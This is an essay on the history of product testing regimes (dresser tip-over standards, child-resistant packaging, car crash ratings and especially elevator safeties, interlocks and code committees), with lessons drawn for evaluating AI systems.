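# How public testing of elevators, cars and consumer products broadened, and what that suggests for AI evaluation

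## What a public testing regime is and how one can broaden

A public testing regime is a set of tests in which someone other than a product's maker decides what the tests contain, runs them or publishes the results, and in which the results have consequences for the product. In the United States, elevators, cars and many household goods now fall under such regimes. At first, makers chose their own tests and reported their own results. Over about 150 years, engineering committees, government agencies and others took over some of this work, and the tests came to cover more of what happens in ordinary use. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from this history for artificial intelligence (AI), a field that relies heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers score their systems.

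Bedroom dressers are a good first case because they are simple and the records are unusually complete. ASTM International, whose committees write voluntary technical standards, first published a stability test for dressers in 2000. In the 2019 version, a tester placed the empty dresser on a hard, level floor and pulled out every drawer, and the dresser had to stay upright. In a second test, the tester opened one drawer at a time and hung about 50 pounds on it to represent a five-year-old child. Manufacturers could design their dressers to pass these tests.

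The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that regulates household products, compared this target with what had happened in people's homes. In its *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022), CPSC staff counted 95 children killed since 2000 when a dresser or similar unit with no television on it fell. The drawers held something in 53 of the 56 deaths where reports mentioned whether they were empty, and the floor was carpeted in 47 of the 58 where reports mentioned the floor. In the 49 cases where anyone knew what the child had been doing, the child had usually been climbing.

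In CPSC's stability tests, carpet made dressers easier to tip. The count alone could not show this, because carpet is common in bedrooms. Clothes in an open drawer also made dressers easier to tip by shifting the center of gravity toward the front feet, though clothes in a closed drawer made them steadier. A climbing child can exert more force than their weight at rest. The ASTM test did not account for carpet, clothes or the extra force from climbing.

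### Kinds of test

A *manufacturer's specification* is a performance target that the maker chooses and checks for itself. For example, a furniture company might decide that its drawer runners should survive 20,000 openings, then count the openings in its own workshop. Engineers distinguish verification ("did we build the system right?") from validation ("did we build the right system?"). *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, argues that both checks compare parts with a specification under conditions assumed in advance, and that neither generally captures how the whole system behaves in use.

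A *minimum standard* is a level that a product must reach to be sold or used, with a pass or fail result. A company cannot lower a minimum standard that it misses, as it could with its own specification. In *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, Congress defines a car safety standard as "a minimum standard for motor vehicle or motor vehicle equipment performance". No single company writes voluntary standards such as ASTM's, but no law compels companies to meet them. When CPSC staff tested 61 dressers in 2016, 31 failed the voluntary stability requirements.

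A *published rating* is a graded test result given to buyers so they can compare products. Two cars may both meet every minimum standard yet differ in safety, and crash ratings show buyers that difference. The legal basis for these ratings is a different chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, which requires the Secretary of Transportation to give car buyers safety information in a simple form that lets them compare makes and models.

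An *acceptance test* happens once, before a product is sold or put into service. A *periodic inspection* is a repeated check of a product in service, after wear, neglect and misuse. For example, an elevator door lock that works on opening day may have worn loose ten years later. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Conveyance Regulations* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, provide for both. A licensed mechanic tests a new elevator while a licensed inspector watches, and an inspector then checks it every year. A private inspector hired by the owner must not be affiliated with the owner or with the contractor or mechanic whose work is under inspection. The two kinds of check overlap a little in practice, because a major alteration to an old elevator requires a new acceptance test.

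The last type is the *user-centered standard*, whose test represents the people who use the product and the way they use it. It is often also a minimum standard. Child-resistant packaging is the clearest example. According to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85% of the children in a test must fail to open the package within the first five minutes. CPSC could instead have required every cap to resist a set twisting force. A laboratory could have checked that ordinary minimum standard without involving children, but the results would not have shown whether a four-year-old can get to the pills.

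### Six questions

A regime broadens when it adds to any of six things: who writes the test, which hazards it covers, which people it represents, under what conditions the tester runs it, at what stage of the product's life, and who sees the result. For example, an elevator brake catches the car when its cable breaks, but it doesn't stop a landing door from opening onto an empty shaft. A device called an interlock addresses that hazard by keeping the car still until the door is locked. A code that covered only the brake would broaden by adding the interlock, even if the same people still wrote it.

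The dresser regime has since changed on some of the six points. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) made a revised ASTM standard mandatory from September of that year, and the agency's guidance page, *Clothing Storage Units*, describes the tests that dressers must now pass.

| Question | ASTM test of 2019 (voluntary) | ASTM test since September 2023 (compulsory) |
|---|---|---|
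| Who writes it? | An ASTM subcommittee, with CPSC staff at its meetings | ASTM, subject to CPSC's acceptance |
| Which hazard? | Tipping over | Tipping over |
| Which people? | A child of five, as a 50-pound weight | A child, as a 60-pound weight |
| What conditions? | Empty drawers, hard level floor | Loaded drawers in some configurations, a block under the rear legs in place of carpet, a 10-pound horizontal force |
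| What stage of life? | New | New |
| Who sees the result? | Buyers see a warning label but no score | Buyers see a warning label but no score |

The largest change is in the conditions. Nobody rechecks a dresser after five years of use, and a shopper still cannot tell a dresser that barely passes from one that passes easily. CPSC tried to give shoppers that information with a November 2022 rule, which would have required a hang tag with stability data on every unit in the shop. But Congress had provided in a law known as STURDY that an adequate voluntary standard would supersede CPSC's rule. CPSC judged the new ASTM standard adequate, so the rule and its hang tag requirement never took effect.

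Other regimes are also broad in some respects and narrow in others. Congress first provided for comparable crash information in 1972, which gave the results a large new audience. But the U.S. Code defines crashworthiness, the quality that crash tests measure, as "the protection a passenger motor vehicle gives its passengers", which leaves out pedestrians. Congress waited until 2021 to direct the Secretary to work out how to inform buyers about technology that protects pedestrians and cyclists. Colorado's elevator rules cover an elevator's working life through yearly inspections, but they exclude elevators in single-family homes.

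Sometimes a change replaces part of a test instead of adding to it. The packaging rules also include a test for adults, because a bottle that nobody can open is no use to the patient. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced the panel of 100 adults aged 18 to 45 with 100 adults aged 50 to 70. This broadens the test only if younger adults can open whatever older adults can, which seems safe to assume for bottle caps but might not be for other products.

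All this makes it hard to rank whole regimes by breadth. There is no common scale for deciding whether an elevator code with yearly inspections but no ratings is broader than a crash-test program with ratings but no inspections. It is more useful to compare regimes on one question at a time.

### Validity and reliability

Broadening a testing regime is useful only if the new test measures better than the old one or measures something the old one missed. How well a test measures depends on its *reliability*, the degree to which repeating it gives the same result, and its *validity*, the degree to which its result predicts what happens in use. A reliable test can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds too heavy.

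The dresser test was quite reliable. *2016 Tipover Briefing Package Test Results Update*, by CPSC engineers Borlase and Stadnik (2017), reports on a retest of 27 dressers that had failed with a weight on one drawer. Staff repeated the test because they had first used a strap of the wrong length. They used two weights, 48.54 and 49.66 pounds, both within ASTM's tolerance of 48 to 52 pounds. Twenty-five of the 27 dressers failed again with either weight. One of the other two stayed up under the lighter weight and fell under the heavier, so a difference of 1.12 pounds decided whether it passed. This flaw affects only dresser designs that are close to the line between passing and failing.

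Whether a test is valid is a separate question. For the 2022 rule, CPSC staff reviewed 361 nonfatal incidents in which a dresser had tipped with a child nearby or on it, and tried to determine whether each dresser met the ASTM standard. They could do so for 156 dressers, and 50 of those, about a third, had tipped despite meeting the standard.

That sounds damning, though the figure means little until one knows how many dressers in American homes would have passed. CPSC had two samples that bear on this. In 2016, 30 of 61 dressers met the stability requirements. If that share held everywhere, the arithmetic is

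(106 ÷ 31) ÷ (50 ÷ 30) ≈ 2,

so a dresser that failed the test was about twice as likely to appear in the incident reports as one that passed. In 2018, 171 of 188 dressers passed, and with that share the same sum gives about 21. Neither sample describes what stood in people's bedrooms between 2005 and 2022, the years the reports cover, and the reports are themselves a haphazard collection. The test probably did separate worse dressers from better ones. How sharply, these data cannot settle, and meeting the standard plainly did not make a dresser safe around a climbing child.

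U.S. Congress' *HR 2211*, an earlier bill on dressers that passed the House but is not the text that became law, called for "objective, repeatable, and measurable tests that simulate real world use". Repeatability and realism conflict because carpets and children vary. A test with a real carpet and a real child would give different results each time, and it would endanger the child. The current test instead uses a block under the rear legs and a 60-pound weight, which is more realistic than testing on a bare floor but easier to repeat than testing in a real bedroom.

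A fixed procedure also lets makers design to the test, which means improving a product's result under test conditions without a matching improvement in use. Borlase and Stadnik described a dresser with a stop that halted the drawer at less than a fifth of its travel, so the tester could not place the weight properly. The more exactly a committee specifies a test, the easier it may be to design to it.

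### Dates

The early elevator dates below are from *A Brief History of Elevators*, by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Kroll and colleagues give the date of Ralph Nader's book, which attacked the car industry's view that drivers were to blame for crashes.

| Year | Product | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1854 | Elevators | Elisha Otis demonstrates a device that stops the car if the cable snaps |
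| 1857 | Elevators | Otis's company installs a passenger elevator in a New York department store |
| 1921 | Elevators | Engineers publish the first edition of A17.1, the American elevator safety code |
| 1965 | Cars | Nader publishes *Unsafe at Any Speed* |
| 1966 | Cars | Congress authorizes federal safety standards for cars |
| 1970 | Household products | Congress passes the Poison Prevention Packaging Act |
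| 1972 | Cars | Congress provides for comparable crash information for buyers |
| 1995 | Household products | CPSC brings older adults into its packaging tests |
| 2000 | Household products | ASTM publishes its first dresser standard |
| 2016 | Elevators | New Jersey proposes to end six-month inspections |
| 2021 | Cars | Congress adds pedestrians and cyclists to the law on buyer information |
| 2023 | Household products | CPSC makes the revised ASTM dresser standard compulsory |

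Reading such a list as a shift from manufacturer to user combines at least two claims, that makers lost control of the tests and that the tests came to resemble real use, and either could be true without the other. Weidinger and colleagues describe roughly such a shift for cars. The industry first blamed drivers, then attention turned to how well the car protected the people inside and later, in Europe, to pedestrians and cyclists as well. Their account may well be right about what the tests cover.

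Some changes also narrowed a testing regime in at least one respect. The New Jersey Department of Community Affairs' *Elimination of Six-Month Elevator Inspections* (2016) proposed inspecting elevators less often, which may have been sensible if the extra inspections found little. In 2023, responsibility for writing the dresser test returned from a federal agency to the organization whose earlier test the agency had judged inadequate. The new test was much closer to conditions in a real bedroom than the one it replaced, but buyers lost the hang tag.

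## What elevator makers demonstrated and what killed passengers

The old dresser test covered the right hazard under unrealistic conditions. The best-known elevator demonstrations had a different weakness. They mostly worked, but the real danger they addressed was a minor cause of death in the earliest detailed records of fatal elevator accidents. *Hazard coverage* is the share of the harm from using a product that comes from the hazards a test addresses. A test can be reliable, and valid for what happens when one particular part breaks, and still have poor hazard coverage.

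### The cut rope

In May 1854, the inventor Elisha Otis showed a hoist at the New York Crystal Palace, an exhibition hall for art and industry. The *New York Tribune* reported that he rode up and down on the platform and occasionally cut the rope holding it up. Elevator World's *Elisha Otis’ “Improved Elevator”*, by the architectural historian Lee Gray, confirms this part of an often repeated story. Gray found no evidence from the time that Otis shouted "All safe, gentlemen, all safe", or that the showman P.T. Barnum paid for the exhibit.

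Two wooden posts guided the platform, each with a row of teeth on its inner side. A taut rope held a pair of catches, or pawls, clear of the teeth. When the rope went slack, a stiff spring pushed the pawls into the teeth and the platform stopped. Scientific American's *Hold the Elevator* (2013) quotes the magazine's November 1854 article, which assured readers that if the rope broke "no injury or accident can possibly occur".

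Otis had shown only that the pawls caught the platform when the frame was in good order and the rope went slack at once. He repeated this often enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. Albert Betteley, a Boston engineer with a rival device, described in an 1859 patent what could still go wrong. Friction on a broken rope might keep it tight enough to hold the pawls back, and by the time they engaged, the car could be moving fast enough to destroy the teeth. Elevator World's *Elisha Otis at Crystal Palace, Part 2* sets this criticism beside an advertisement from the same year in which Otis boasted of hundreds of tests without a failure.

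Gray's *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935* describes an accident in February 1861 that at least partly supports Betteley. Workers at the Struelens & Palmer factory in New York had replaced the rope on an Otis elevator without securing it properly. It came loose as the loaded car started down from the fifth floor, and the safety device did not catch until the second floor. The jolt killed an employee and injured Nazaire Struelens, who was standing near the landing. Otis said the car's frame was too distorted for the spring to work. The next month Struelens reached for the control rope, slipped, and fell to his death down the unguarded shaft. A perfect rope safety would have prevented the February accident but not his fall.

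### Eggs, nails and water

Albert Ellithorpe's alternative was to make the lowest 20 feet of the shaft airtight, so that a falling car compressed the air beneath it and came to rest on the cushion. *A Hazardous Experiment*, an 1881 report in New Zealand's Evening Post, describes a trial in a Philadelphia dry goods store. Ellithorpe's son and a reporter got into the car with four eggs on a bed of nails and several tumblers filled to the brim with water. Someone cut the rope at the fourth floor, and the car fell about 75 feet. Both men walked out, no egg had cracked, and no water had spilled.

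According to the report, the men never felt the shock in the least, which is hard to take literally. If the car fell freely for 55 feet and the cushion stopped it over the last 20, the floor pushed up on them with an average of 75 ÷ 20 = 3.75 times their weight. Friction and air higher in the shaft would have reduced this force somewhat. The result was impressive, but it came from one drop in one building and depended on a closed door at the bottom of the shaft, because an open one would have let the air out. The trial did not test what happens when somebody steps through an upstairs door and the car isn't there.

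Rope failure was a reasonable worry. Otis's 1859 advertisement claimed that breaking ropes on other makers' hoists had killed ten men in New York within four years. That is a seller's figure, and there is better evidence from mines. Rosin's *The Other Otis Legend* cites British mining statistics published in 1848, in which failed ropes and chains caused 89 of 415 deaths, about 21%. The inventor Edward Fourdrinier stood on a loaded basket over a mine shaft while someone cut its rope, several years before Otis did much the same in New York.

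Inventors also knew about the danger at the landing. By 1835, a hoist in an English mill at Belper had gates that opened only when the platform was there. Betteley patented a door interlock in 1859, the same year he complained about pawls. In his 1892 patent, one of several designs in Elevator World's *A History of Elevator Doors*, Charles Judson called it "well known" that people fell to their deaths through shaft doors left open. Ignorance of the hazard therefore can't explain why most cities went decades without requiring a remedy, a delay discussed in a later section.

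### Deaths in New York and Chicago

No national agency counted elevator deaths before the 1920s. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics*, also by Gray, compiles what cities and states recorded. The table combines those records with coroners' totals from a 1921 federal study.

| Place | Years | Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 1870–1894 | Department of Health | Slow, steady rise |
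| New York City | 1895–1899 | No complete record found | Unknown |
| New York City | 1900s | City records | Rising again |
| Manhattan only | 1907–1918 | Coroner | 721, about 60 a year |
| Chicago | 1870–1880 | No record found | Unknown |
| Chicago | 1881–1890 | Department of Health | About 13 a year |
| Chicago | 1891–1900 | Department of Health | About 15 a year |
| Chicago | 1901–1905 | Department of Health | About 17 a year |
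| Cook County, including Chicago | December 1904–March 1916 | Coroner | 401, about 35 a year |

The apparent doubling of deaths around Chicago after 1905, from 17 to 35, is not good evidence of a sudden rise in danger, because the coroner covered a larger area than the city's health department and may have counted differently. Even within one agency's series, the numbers of elevators and riders were growing. Manhattan's Bureau of Buildings published the number of passenger elevators in service only from 1911. For most of the period, then, these counts show that elevators regularly killed people, but not whether the average ride was becoming safer.

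### How people died

Two engineers at the Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, conducted the federal study. For *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks*, Oakes and Dickinson (1921) collected accident records and inspected elevators to help the engineers then drafting a national safety code. The code's drafters argued most about how to protect people at the shaft doors, and the Cook County records are directly relevant to that argument.

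| Cause of death, Cook County, 1904–1916 | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fall down the shaft | 169 | 42% |
| Crushing between the car and a floor, wall or door | 152 | 38% |
| Falling elevator | 24 | 6% |
| Blow from the elevator | 23 | 6% |
| Crushing by a counterweight | 12 | 3% |
| Crushing in the elevator | 8 | 2% |
| Falling object, machinery or unknown cause | 13 | 3% |

Falls down the shaft and crushing at the landing together killed 321 people, about 13 times as many as the 24 killed by falling elevators. A rope safety that never failed could have saved at most 24 of the 401 people killed, and probably fewer, since cars can fall for reasons other than a broken rope.

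The Cook County count comes from half a century after Otis's exhibit, and makers had been selling rope safeties the whole time. Perhaps so few people died in falling cars because the safeties worked, so we can't conclude from the count that his invention saved few lives. The count does show that by the early 20th century most of the remaining danger lay elsewhere, and that improving rope safeties further could have saved very few more lives. There is no comparable count for the 1850s, when rope failure may well have caused a larger share of deaths.

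The pattern was similar in Manhattan, where 292 of the 721 deaths were falls down the shaft and 335 were crushings at the landing. The other 94, or 13%, include deaths of workmen in the shaft as well as those from broken cables and falling cars. *MFDJ 05/17/19* (2019), a post on the blog Decidedly Grim, quotes a history of New York's medical examiner that counts 87 elevator deaths in one year of the Jazz Age, including 47 from falls into open shafts, 36 from crushing by doors, and three from snapped cables. Elevator World's *Elevator and Escalator Data Study*, which uses records up to 2016, found that falls to a lower level still caused most elevator-related deaths among workers.

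The distinction between falling and crushing deaths is less clear than these tables suggest. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019) compares two accounts of a death in Chicago's Reliance Building in 1906. The coroner's office wrote that the man was "crushed between floor and elevator" while trying to board before the gates closed. A newspaper reported that he saw the doors half open on the seventh floor, stepped through, fell ten feet onto the roof of the car and rolled off the side, where the car crushed him against the wall. A clerk could have recorded his death as either a fall or a crushing. Both categories cover accidents at the landing, so their total of 321 is more reliable than the separate counts.

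But a door device could not have prevented all 321. Many deaths in this period involved freight elevators, which often had open platforms and gates that covered only the lower half of the opening. Workers leaned over these gates to look for the car, and it came down on them. This happened to Frank Sessions in 1888 at a casket factory in Worcester, Massachusetts. The car squeezed his neck into a gap of an inch and five-eighths, but he survived. The official report still described the opening as "amply guarded".

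### The 73.8% figure

Oakes and Dickinson claim in their abstract that well-designed interlocks might prevent "73.8 per cent of all fatal accidents". In the body of the paper, they apply that number only to deaths among the public and give 54% for industrial employees. The difference matters because employees made up more than half of the deaths in the paper's national data.

Oakes and Dickinson call these figures weighted averages of their tables, but 73.8% matches a single line in one table, which records 150 falls and 150 crushings among 407 deaths of members of the public. That table draws on newspaper reports of elevator accidents across the United States from January 1913 to July 1918. Oakes and Dickinson found the reports through clipping bureaus, businesses that subscribed to thousands of papers and magazines and cut out articles on whatever subject a client requested. Applying the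 paper's percentages to employees and the public together attributes about 60% of the deaths in the clippings to landing accidents.

Clippings were a sensible source when no official national count existed, but they missed many deaths. The bureaus found 978 in 67 months, or about 175 a year for the whole country. Coroners recorded about 95 a year in Manhattan and Cook County combined, which would leave only 80 for the rest of the country, where Philadelphia alone averaged 16.

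Any undercount probably skewed the mix of accidents, because the missing deaths probably differed from the recorded ones. An editor might well run a story about a car that plunged with passengers aboard and skip one about a laborer who fell down a warehouse shaft. This would make falling cars look more common than they were and landing deaths less common. The coroners' records are consistent with that guess, since landing accidents account for 80% of deaths in Cook County and 87% in Manhattan. But those two places were not typical of the country, and the true national figure could be higher or lower than 73.8%.

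### Interlocks and door contacts

By the 1910s building owners could buy two kinds of protection for a shaft door, which could prevent different kinds of deaths. One, the *contact*, is an electric switch that keeps the car from moving while the door is open. It does not lock the door, so once the car has gone, only an ordinary latch keeps someone from opening the door onto an empty shaft. Oakes and Dickinson had several hundred of these latches examined, and 30% were out of order. Some were so badly designed that a door closed quickly would bounce open before the latch caught.

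An *interlock* also has a lock separate from the latch. This lock must close before the car can start, and it holds the door shut while the car is elsewhere. A contact mainly guards against crushing when a car moves off with someone in the doorway, while an interlock also guards against falls into the shaft, which killed another 169 people in Cook County.

Some interlocks worked through rods and levers, and others used a mechanical lock with an electrical circuit to hold the car. Many of the mechanical ones also kept the door shut unless the car was within three or four inches of the landing, to prevent tripping. At the engineers' request, a large insurance company listed every tripping accident on the elevators it insured in 1919. More people had tripped when the car was within three inches of the landing than when it was farther away. People stumble over a small step they don't notice,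 and Oakes and Dickinson concluded that better lighting at the threshold would do more good than keeping the door shut.

### The field survey

An interlock protects passengers only if it still works after years of slamming doors. In 1918 and 1919, Bureau of Standards inspectors examined passenger elevators in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and New York City. In many smaller towns they inspected nearly every elevator. In large cities they inspected every elevator in selected blocks, including those between Fifth Avenue and Broadway from 36th to 45th Street in Manhattan. The 852 elevators they examined had more than 10,800 landings, and about 4,400 of those landings had an interlock or a contact.

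The buildings fell into three classes based on traffic and maintenance. Class A buildings, such as large offices and department stores, had heavy traffic and their own maintenance crews. Class B buildings, such as lofts and small city hotels, had heavy traffic but no regular maintenance. Class C buildings had light traffic and little maintenance.

| Place | Did the law require interlocks? | Landings with a device | Share not working | Class A | Class B | Class C |
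|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania outside its largest cities | Yes | 513 | 9% | 7% | 12% | 2% |
| New Jersey | Yes | 1,239 | 6% | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| Philadelphia | Yes | 503 | 13% | 2% | 58% | None inspected |
| Uptown New York | No | 229 | 22% | Few | 22%, nearly all Class B | None reported |
| Downtown New York | No | 1,926 | 0.1% | 0.1% | None inspected | None inspected |

Maintenance mattered far more than anything else in the table. Across the places where Oakes and Dickinson reported the classes separately, with downtown New York added to Class A, 40 of 3,324 devices (1.2%) had failed in Class A buildings, compared with 146 of 762 (19%) in Class B. Downtown New York had no interlock law, yet owners there had installed devices at more than a third of their landings, and only two of the devices were out of order. Uptown, 92% of landings had no device.

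These averages make the devices look more reliable than they were. Oakes and Dickinson believed that Class B buildings had by far the largest share of elevators in almost any city, but most of the devices they examined were in Class A buildings. The same imbalance makes it risky to compare designs. In New Jersey, none of the 667 electromechanical interlocks had failed, compared with 12% of the mechanical ones, but three-quarters of the electromechanical interlocks were in a single group of well-maintained Class A buildings. In uptown New York, a third of the electromechanical interlocks were broken.

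For Class B in Philadelphia, inspectors found broken interlocks at 57 of 99 landings, but the paper's final count is 28. Oakes and Dickinson dropped the other 29 failures, all from one group of buildings that the city inspector had "evidently" overlooked, because they considered the group unrepresentative. But a field survey ought to find such buildings. The paper also seems to have left the total at 99, which gives a failure rate of 28%. Removing the group's landings from the total as well would leave at most 70, for a failure rate of at least 40%.

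### Did interlocks save lives in Philadelphia?

Philadelphia required interlocks on passenger elevators but not on freight elevators, and Oakes and Dickinson considered its record their most striking evidence. In 1918 the city's elevators killed 23 people, 19 of them on freight elevators. Of the four who died on passenger elevators, three were operators or mechanics. The engineers credited the interlocks and the way the city administered its code.

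The contrast is weaker than it looks, because freight elevators were more dangerous for other reasons. They had open platforms and low gates, few factories employed a dedicated operator, and workers hopped on and off while the platform was moving. Freight elevators would probably have had more deaths even if no elevator in the city had interlocks. The paper also doesn't say how many elevators of each kind there were or how many trips they made, so 4 and 19 are not rates. It gives no figures from before the law, and some of the city's interlocks had already been in service for 15 years.

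If the field survey was right that more than half of the interlocks in Philadelphia's ordinary buildings were broken, it is odd to give interlocks so much of the credit for a year in which only one passenger died. The 99 landings surveyed may have been a bad sample, or trained operators may have been preventing accidents that the locks would not have prevented. A single year with one death is also weak evidence for any claim. A comparison of death rates on passenger elevators in Philadelphia and Manhattan would have been better evidence, since Manhattan had no interlock law and published how many passenger elevators it had.

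Even so, the case for interlocks does not rest on Philadelphia. It rests on the causes of death, and there it survives quite pessimistic assumptions. Suppose Cook County had put an interlock on every landing and they had failed as often as Philadelphia's worst, with only 42 in 99 working. If deaths were spread evenly across landings, the working ones would have covered

321 × 42 ÷ 99 ≈ 136 deaths.

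Even if an interlock could have prevented only half of these deaths, because of half-height gates and similar problems, it would still have saved 68 people, nearly three times the 24 that a flawless rope safety could have saved.

### The emergency switch

An interlock that stops a car when a door is open will also stop it during a fire, or when a contact fails between floors. Elevators therefore had an emergency release, a switch in the car that let the operator override the door protection. On many elevators the switch stayed on until someone turned it off, and meanwhile only the latches protected the doors on that shaft.

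Oakes and Dickinson reported a separate inspection of how people used this switch in uptown New York, covering 43 elevators with 504 landings. The door protection worked at 225 landings. At 148, or 29.4%, the equipment was sound, but the elevator was running with the emergency switch on. At 131, or 26%, the device had broken down and someone had switched it off or disconnected it. More than half of the landings were unprotected, although every one had an interlock. Most of the devices in this inspection were cheap and poorly designed, which may explain the breakdowns better than it explains the use of the emergency switch. During the main survey, inspectors had also found operators tying up or plugging the gate contacts on 7 of 22 cars.

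A test of the interlock would have passed those 148 landings, since the lock and the circuit were sound. Oakes and Dickinson recommended changing the release switch so that it works only while the operator holds it in place, and the first edition of the national code adopted this in 1921. According to Elevator World's *Emergency Access to Elevator Shafts*, that edition also required the operator to break a glass cover to reach the switch. The 1925 edition dropped the glass, and the 1931 edition brought it back and required an outside authority to test each make of release.

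None of this covers other ways of defeating an interlock. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, described a much later death in which a car started upward with its doors open and crushed a person who was trying to climb in. Investigators found that someone had removed a wire from the elevator's controller and reattached it one terminal away from the correct one, which bypassed the door interlocks.

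## Who wrote the elevator code and who enforced it

In the 1910s, most cities did not require interlocks. Over the next two decades, committees of engineers, insurers, officials and elevator makers wrote national rules, and states and cities decided whether to enforce them. Elevator makers supplied much of the knowledge in those rules, which is different from controlling them. For example, a rope maker can explain to a committee how a fastening fails without having the power to block its rule on fastenings.

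### California's safety orders

*Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), dates early local elevator rules in San Francisco, Boston and New York to 1911–1914. Elevator makers, insurers and the Bureau of Standards helped draft them, mostly from field experience, anecdotes and accident reports, and the rules varied from city to city.

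California left a fuller record of how it wrote its rules. In 1915 the state's Industrial Accident Commission set up elevator subcommittees in San Francisco and Los Angeles. According to Elevator World's *California’s Elevator Safety Orders, 1915-1918*, the members came from building owners' associations, the elevator constructors' union, insurance companies, Otis, several iron works and public agencies. The San Francisco group's first chair was the county coroner, while Otis employees chaired the Los Angeles group throughout.

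The subcommittees published 37 draft orders in 1916 and defended them at public hearings. One draft called for a switch at the bottom landing that would stop the car from coming down on anyone working in the pit, but the subcommittees dropped it after the hearings. Elevator World doesn't identify who objected, so the objections may have come from owners avoiding a cost or from engineers with a better idea.

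One witness at the hearings presented evidence that a badly fastened rope had killed someone. Nobody had good data on fastenings, so the commission hired a San Francisco testing firm to pull fastened ropes until they broke. A union mechanic made most of the samples, and two rope companies made the rest. No rope reached the strength listed in its maker's catalogue. In most cases the fastening seemed to have weakened the rope, so the catalogue figures may have been accurate for the rope alone. But elevator designers had been using those figures to calculate safety margins, so the committee advised them to allow larger ones. The commission initiated and paid for the tests, and the industry supplied the ropes and the skill.

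The orders took effect in October 1916, with revisions in April 1918. A 1917 state law required periodic inspection of workplace elevators and made it a crime to run one without a permit. Enforcement may have come later, since the Code Reporter's *Employee Safety*, which is based partly on memory, says the state was ready to begin only by 1920.

### Two accounts of the 1917 code

Later histories and a 1921 account disagree about who wrote the first national code. Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 1* credits a 1917 code to the Elevator Manufacturers' Association. ASME's *Heavy Lifting* also describes manufacturers writing codes first, with ASME taking over after the First World War. But Oakes and Dickinson, the Bureau of Standards engineers who surveyed interlocks, wrote in 1921 that ASME's own subcommittee on the protection of industrial workers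 had prepared a code that ASME published in 1917.

Oakes and Dickinson are the better source on ASME's role, because the Bureau began working with ASME's committee in 1918. According to a November 1921 magazine report, the first edition of the national code took about five years, which would put ASME's engineers at work by about 1916. The manufacturers' claim has some support too, since Elevator World's *The National Elevator Industry, Inc* gives their 1917 document its own title, *Uniform Regulations for the Construction and Installation of Passenger and Freight Elevators*. Perhaps each group issued a code that year, or perhaps ASME published a text that the manufacturers had largely drafted. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that ASME took no part until after the war, but not to settle whether there were two documents or one.

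The manufacturers' association represented only part of the industry. Its founding members were independent companies that had resisted joining Otis, and they didn't belong to the same association as Otis until the 1930s.

### Who sat on the committees

ASME's Committee on the Protection of Industrial Workers led the work on the 1921 edition, and none of its members had a direct connection with the elevator industry. Another 55 people helped, including 24 from elevator companies and related firms. Elevator World puts the industry's share of the whole team at 37%, presumably by including about ten committee members in the total, since 24 of 55 is 44%.

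For the next edition, ASME shared sponsorship with the Bureau of Standards and the American Institute of Architects. The new committee had 37 seats, divided among 24 associations, boards and agencies.

| Document | Group | Members | From the elevator industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 code | Lead committee | About 10 | 0 |
| 1921 code | Other participants | 55 | 24, from 15 companies |
| 1925 code | Full committee | 37 | 9, from 6 companies |
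| 1931 code | Full committee | 37 | The same 9 |

These counts are decent evidence that the industry did not formally control the code. By 1979, a change to the code needed a two-thirds vote of its main committee. If the 1925 committee had used the same rule, 25 votes would have been needed to pass a change and 13 to block one, so the nine industry members could not have done either alone.

The counts are much weaker evidence about influence, partly because they depend on who belongs to "the industry". John Upp, who chaired the 1921 lead committee, managed General Electric's switchboard department, and six other participants from outside the elevator industry were also associated with General Electric. In 1925 a trade group for electric motor makers had its own seat. All of these people fall outside the industry count, though their employers may well have wanted to sell equipment to elevator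 companies.

The problem is worse in later rosters. ASME's *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators* (2004) lists 30 members of the main committee, not counting its secretary. Seven of them (23%) worked for Otis, Schindler, Kone or Thyssen Krupp, and three more worked for companies that make parts, which brings the share to 33%. Many others were consultants, and a roster of employers doesn't show any ties they had to manufacturers. Edward Donoghue, for example, is listed under his own firm, but he had been code engineer for the manufacturers' association in 1978 and was its managing director in 2014.

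Counting committee seats also reveals little about who does the work. George Reppert, an Otis engineer, served on the code's committees from 1925 to 1971. Of the 16 subcommittees for the 1955 edition, he chaired three, was secretary of seven and sat on two more, according to Elevator World's *The A17.1 Centennial*. A membership list would count him once, but someone who drafts the text and keeps the minutes for that many groups has plenty of chances to shape the result.

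A better test of control would be whether rules that makers opposed still passed. The dispute over door protection would be a good case, but Oakes and Dickinson didn't record which side the makers took.

### From voluntary code to law

The national code has legal force only where a state or city adopts it, often with changes, and each adoption usually specifies a particular edition. One copy of the 2004 edition carries a notice that Minnesota, Montana, Michigan, Ohio and Kansas City, among others, required it.

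Even in the text of the code, the committee left much to local officials. ASME's *A Safety Code for Elevators Dumbwaiters and Escalators* (1925) let the enforcing authority grant exceptions in cases of hardship if it was clear that "reasonable safety" would remain, and invited officials to consult the committee first. The committee therefore kept some influence over how officials interpreted the rules after publication.

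The 1925 edition also marked each rule with a number showing whether and when it should apply to existing elevators. Some rules applied at once, some after 6, 12 or 24 months, some when the owner next replaced the part, and some never. Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 3* quotes the committee's advice that older cities would find it impractical to apply any of the rules retroactively. Exempting existing elevators spared owners a large expense, but it meant that places with the oldest elevators had the weakest protection.

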